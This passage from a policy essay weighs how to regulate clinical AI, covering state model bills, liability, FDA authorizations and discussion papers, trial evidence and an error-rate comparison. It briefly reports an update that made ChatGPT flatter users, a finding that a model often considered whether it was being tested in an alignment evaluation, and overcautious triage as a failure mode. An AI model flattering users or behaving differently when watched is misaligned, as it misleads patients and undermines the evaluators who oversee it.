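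Some groups would rather have the states decide what clinical AI may do. ALEC, an organization that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, has a model bill called the *Clinical AI Services Act*. It would recognize autonomous clinical AI as a new type of health care provider whose services states could pay for. A similar draft, the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would base the license on whether the system informs or acts and on how serious the condition is. Its findings state that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human professionals, whereas Illinois gave protecting those interests as one of the reasons for its therapy law.

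Both drafts separate professional services from commercial products, presumably because states regulate the practice of medicine while the FDA regulates devices. But a state cannot change the federal definition of a device, so a system with a state license might still need the FDA's permission. Bergman advises states to leave testing clinical competence to a federal body and concentrate on scope, supervision and enforcement.

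The people who would work with these systems disagree about who should be liable for them. Under Bressman's plan, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for riskier functions, and the developer would become liable as the system gained independence. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying FDA to hold developers responsible for generative devices, on the grounds that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups would benefit from such a rule, but they are right that a doctor cannot inspect a model. The hospital still controls where it uses the system and who monitors it, so it should probably keep some of the liability.

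A harder problem is deciding what the license covers. In *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, Trang (2025) describes a license for the base model, the general system that other companies build on. That model can behave very differently once a company adds its own instructions, databases and screens, so the license would cover products that nobody had tested.

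Base models also change too often for yearly retests to be enough. Such retests would almost certainly have missed the short-lived update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The license would have to apply only to a specific version, or the developer would have to repeat the tests after every substantial change.

### Authorizing one function at a time

The FDA took a narrower approach in April 2018, when it authorized IDx-DR, the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness. A clinic employee with a few hours of training photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends retesting in a year. A human would need a license to make that decision, so the counterfactual-human test would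 have restricted the device regardless of its accuracy.

The company tested the device on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The researchers had decided in advance that it must detect more than 85 percent of patients with more than mild disease and clear more than 82.5 percent of the others. It detected 87 percent and cleared 91 percent. These required scores were a capability threshold in the strict sense, which Utah's prescription trial did not have. FDA limited the permission to adults aged 22 or older with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and a clinic could not assume that the device would find glaucoma.

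The AI exam misses about one in eight patients with the disease, but many people with diabetes never get an eye exam at all. In a 2024 trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to either an AI exam during a diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the exam, compared with 22 percent of those referred. These patients were younger than the ones the 2018 authorization covered, but the trial shows that an imperfect test can do a lot of good when the alternative is often no test.

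IDx-DR was unusually easy to evaluate because it takes one kind of input and gives one of two answers. FDA concedes that for generative systems "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for that kind of testing, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. So far, the agency has dealt with this partly by leaving some software alone and authorizing tightly limited products.

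In January 2026 the FDA released two guidance documents on which digital health tools fall outside its oversight, according to OncoDaily's *What the FDA's New Guidance Signals*. One example, quoted in the National Law Review, is software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider. If the software meets the FDA's other criteria, the agency will not enforce its device rules, which leaves the doctor's judgment as the main safeguard.

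The best precedent for a product that talks to patients is UpDoc's product, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a language model wrapped around a fixed protocol, with clinicians supervising. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared.

FDA has no settled policy on systems with more freedom. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released in August 2026, is a discussion paper that the agency says is neither guidance nor a policy change. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take years, as the main guidance did after FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI.

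The 2026 paper proposes rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics gives some of the paper's examples.

| Function | Where it would rank |
|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Low |
| Advising whether chest pain needs an emergency visit | High, although the system only gives information |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor | Lower than the stroke treatment below |
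| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without a doctor | Higher than the strep prescription |

A licensing rule would treat the last two alike, since a human needs a license for both. The paper's ranking also handles disclaimers sensibly, because telling users to talk to a doctor would not lower a product's rank if its advice still pushed them toward a particular action.

FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to evaluating products, "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). A company would first run large numbers of standard tests of safety, clinical skill and reliability across different patients, with extra tests for systems that carry out several steps on their own. Excessive caution would also count as a failure, so a chatbot could not pass by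 sending everyone to the emergency room. The company would then confirm the results in realistic use. It could run the system silently alongside normal care, have actors play patients, or conduct a full trial for the riskiest products.

This approach borrows heavily from the licensing proposals and differs mainly in what the permission covers. The FDA would judge the finished product for its stated purpose, whereas a practitioner's license could cover a wide range of work even though examiners had tested only some of it. Authorizing each task separately is safer, but it is impractical for a system that can do thousands of them. A broad license is more practical but risks approving the system for tasks it does poorly.

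Judging the finished product avoids the base-model problem, but the company selling the product may not control the model inside it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA is asking how manufacturers should detect changes an outside developer makes. Manufacturers might only have to record some changes, but might need FDA's approval first for others unless a plan agreed in advance already covered them. Innolitics has suggested rerunning the same tests every night, which would at least catch changes the model's developer had not announced.

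In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, finds a more basic gap in the FDA paper. A company has to define an acceptable result before it can test for one, but the paper does not explain how to do that for a product whose answers vary. FDA also asks for advice on how many cases a test should include. Covington adds that the paper does not clarify which functions are medical devices. That could repeat the problem with the state therapy laws, which apply to a company that states a medical purpose but may not apply to one with a general chatbot.

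### Test results and results in use

Some of the best test results come from Microsoft's diagnostic system, which solved up to 85 percent of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025). The 21 doctors in that test solved about 20 percent, but they were generalists who could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by*).

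The test is good evidence that the system can solve difficult, well-documented cases, but not that it would beat a doctor working under normal conditions. It is even weaker evidence of how the system would perform with ordinary patients, who may forget a symptom, describe it badly or ignore the advice.

In a randomized trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 ordinary adults in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

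| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 95 percent of cases | 56 percent |
| People using a model | Under 35 percent | Under 45 percent |

The people who used a model chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. Many left important details out of their messages. The models often mentioned the right condition, but the users did not always pick it out from the other suggestions.

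These models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were healthy people reading a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it differently. But the gap between the models' own scores and their users' scores is so large that a regulator should measure both. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, FDA's paper also notes that it may sometimes be right to evaluate the human and the AI together.

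*Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) reports that Emanuel expects human oversight could make results worse as models become more accurate. This could happen if doctors overruled correct answers more often than wrong ones. A trial could settle the question for a given task by comparing the AI alone, the doctor alone and the two working together. A rule requiring doctors to sign off in every case would assume, without testing, that their oversight helps.

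Replacing the people in such tests with software would be cheaper, and FDA is considering simulated patients. But when Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the results did not reliably predict how real people did. Another problem is that published test questions may have been in the model's training data. FDA asks whether outside organizations could keep some test data secret, which would help. Models also often consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases in an alignment evaluation.

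Capability can therefore be measured well enough for some decisions but not others. The retinopathy trial had a clear right answer for each patient, and a few hundred patients were enough to estimate the error rate. Tests of open-ended advice are much weaker, because experts may disagree about the right answer and the outcome may take months to appear. No test of practical size can rule out rare harms before release, as the arithmetic for driverless cars showed.

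FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterward. Independent clinicians could check samples of real conversations, and the company could repeat the original tests on a schedule. Innolitics strongly favors this trade because a study before release tests one version of the model and can bankrupt a small company. The financial risk matters less to patients than the first reason. Lenz says FDA has offered similar trades in the past but has been reluctant to make them. FDA's TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025, is a partial exception because it lets selected companies offer certain digital health devices without prior authorization while they collect data on how patients do.

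### Compared with what?

Even a perfectly measured error rate must be compared with something before anyone can decide whether to allow a system. The FDA suggests comparing generative devices with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". It also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be the care patients would otherwise get, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. The choice of comparison can reverse the result, as a calculation with invented figures shows.

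Suppose that people with a certain health problem make or receive a wrong decision 4 percent of the time if they use an AI system, 3 percent if they see a professional and 10 percent if they get no help. Suppose also that everyone switches to the AI once it is available. If p is the share who would otherwise have seen a professional, the error rate without the AI is

3p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 7p percent

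| Share who would have seen a professional | Errors without the AI | Errors with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 7.9 percent | 4 percent |
| 60 percent | 5.8 percent | 4 percent |
| 86 percent | About 4 percent | 4 percent |
| 95 percent | 3.35 percent | 4 percent |

The AI breaks even when 10 − 7p equals 4, which puts p at six-sevenths, or about 86 percent. It prevents errors if the share is lower than that and causes them if it is higher. A regulator who compared the system only with a median clinician would reject it in every row, because its 4 percent error rate is worse than the clinician's 3 percent. In the first row, rejecting it would leave the error rate almost twice as high as it would be with the AI.

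The results depend heavily on the assumption that everyone switches to the AI. In the last row, switching lowers the error rate by 6 percentage points for the 5 percent of people who had no help and raises it by 1 point for the 95 percent who had a professional. The AI would still reduce errors overall if fewer than about 32 percent of the people with a professional switched. A company or regulator could therefore improve the result without changing the model, for instance by offering the AI first in clinics that have no doctor, or by having it send users back to a doctor they already have.

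The calculation also counts all errors equally. If the AI's errors did twice as much harm on average as the other errors, its 4 percent would be equivalent to 8 percent, slightly worse than the 7.9 percent in the first row. The AI's errors could also be less harmful on average, since a person with no help may ignore a serious illness until it is too late to treat. A regulator would need to estimate how severe each kind of error is, which is harder than counting errors.

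An average can also hide failures that happen all at once. A system could average a 4 percent error rate over a year by erring 1 percent of the time for eleven months and 37 percent in the twelfth, after a bad update. With 10,000 users a month, errors would jump from 100 to 3,700, and local clinics might be unable to treat everyone affected. Hundreds of separate doctors are very unlikely to fail together. A backup system may not help if it runs on the same model.

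The comparator can also change. If a rural clinic with a 3 percent error rate closes because its patients have moved to an app, people who still want the clinic lose that option. The regulator should then judge the app against the clinic it replaced, even though new users would have no help without the app.

Surveys can estimate how many people lack a doctor or lawyer, but few studies measure how often people without help make mistakes. Until someone measures that, a company can make its product look useful by assuming that its users have no other help, while a profession can make the product look dangerous by assuming that they could all see an excellent professional.

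### The default for an untested system

Testing takes time, and a regulator has to decide whether to allow a system until the results are in. Either choice can lead to more errors. Suppose 100,000 people a year would use the system in the calculation, and 30 percent of them would otherwise have seen a professional. If the system is as good as assumed, keeping it off the market for a year means 3,900 additional errors. If its true error rate is 12 percent, releasing it means 4,100 additional errors. The better default depends on how likely each situation is and how soon someone would notice that the regulator had chosen wrongly.

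The history of drug regulation offers the strongest support for restricting a system until someone shows that it is safe. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous liquid and sold it untested, and more than 100 people died. No law required a safety test, and federal officials could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Laws that punish only false claims to a license leave a similar gap. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

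That default puts the burden of testing on the company when it has the most reason to do the work. After release, a company earns money whether or not it finishes its tests, and millions of users may object if a regulator takes the product away. But a mistaken restriction can last for years. The people the product would have helped rarely complain, because they do not know what they are missing, and a small company may not be able to afford the tests that would lift the restriction.

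Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues for allowing a system until someone shows that it is harmful. Zhang says that regulators have usually been too cautious with new information technologies, and that competition among chatbots and other sources can correct much of the misinformation without a licensing requirement. Companies would still face audits and transparency rules, and courts would hold them liable for proven harm after weighing the risk against the product's usefulness. The argument works well when people can compare answers and learn from mistakes, but a patient who gets the same wrong answer from two chatbots has no reason to doubt it.

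A better reason for this default is that some evidence, such as Waymo's safety record, can come only from use. This reason is less persuasive for legal or medical advice, where harm is much harder to notice than a car crash. If nobody looks for the harm, a rule that depends on proof of it may never take effect.

A legislature could instead use license requirements only to trigger a review. If a human would need a license for the task, the company would have to submit its evidence before offering the service, and a regulator could approve it, set conditions or refuse. License requirements predict danger better than chance, so they may be good enough for deciding what to review, though they are too crude for deciding what to ban. Mistakes about which tasks need a license would also do less harm. For example, Michael Jones, the drone photographer in North Carolina, would have had to file paperwork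 and wait a few weeks before selling his maps.

A review that never ended would amount to a ban, so the law would need a deadline. FDA already has one for early drug research. A company may begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after it files its plans unless the agency objects. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework, whether too strict or too loose, could delay patients' access to useful tools. A short deadline with too few reviewers would make the framework too loose, because dangerous products would go on sale when nobody had read their files in time.

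General chatbots would be the hardest to review, since one product can be used for work in dozens of licensed professions. Sending it to dozens of boards in each of 50 states would be unworkable, so a single office would probably have to decide which uses needed closer review. That office would not cover hacking or biological design, because nobody licenses them, so regulators would still need capability thresholds for both.
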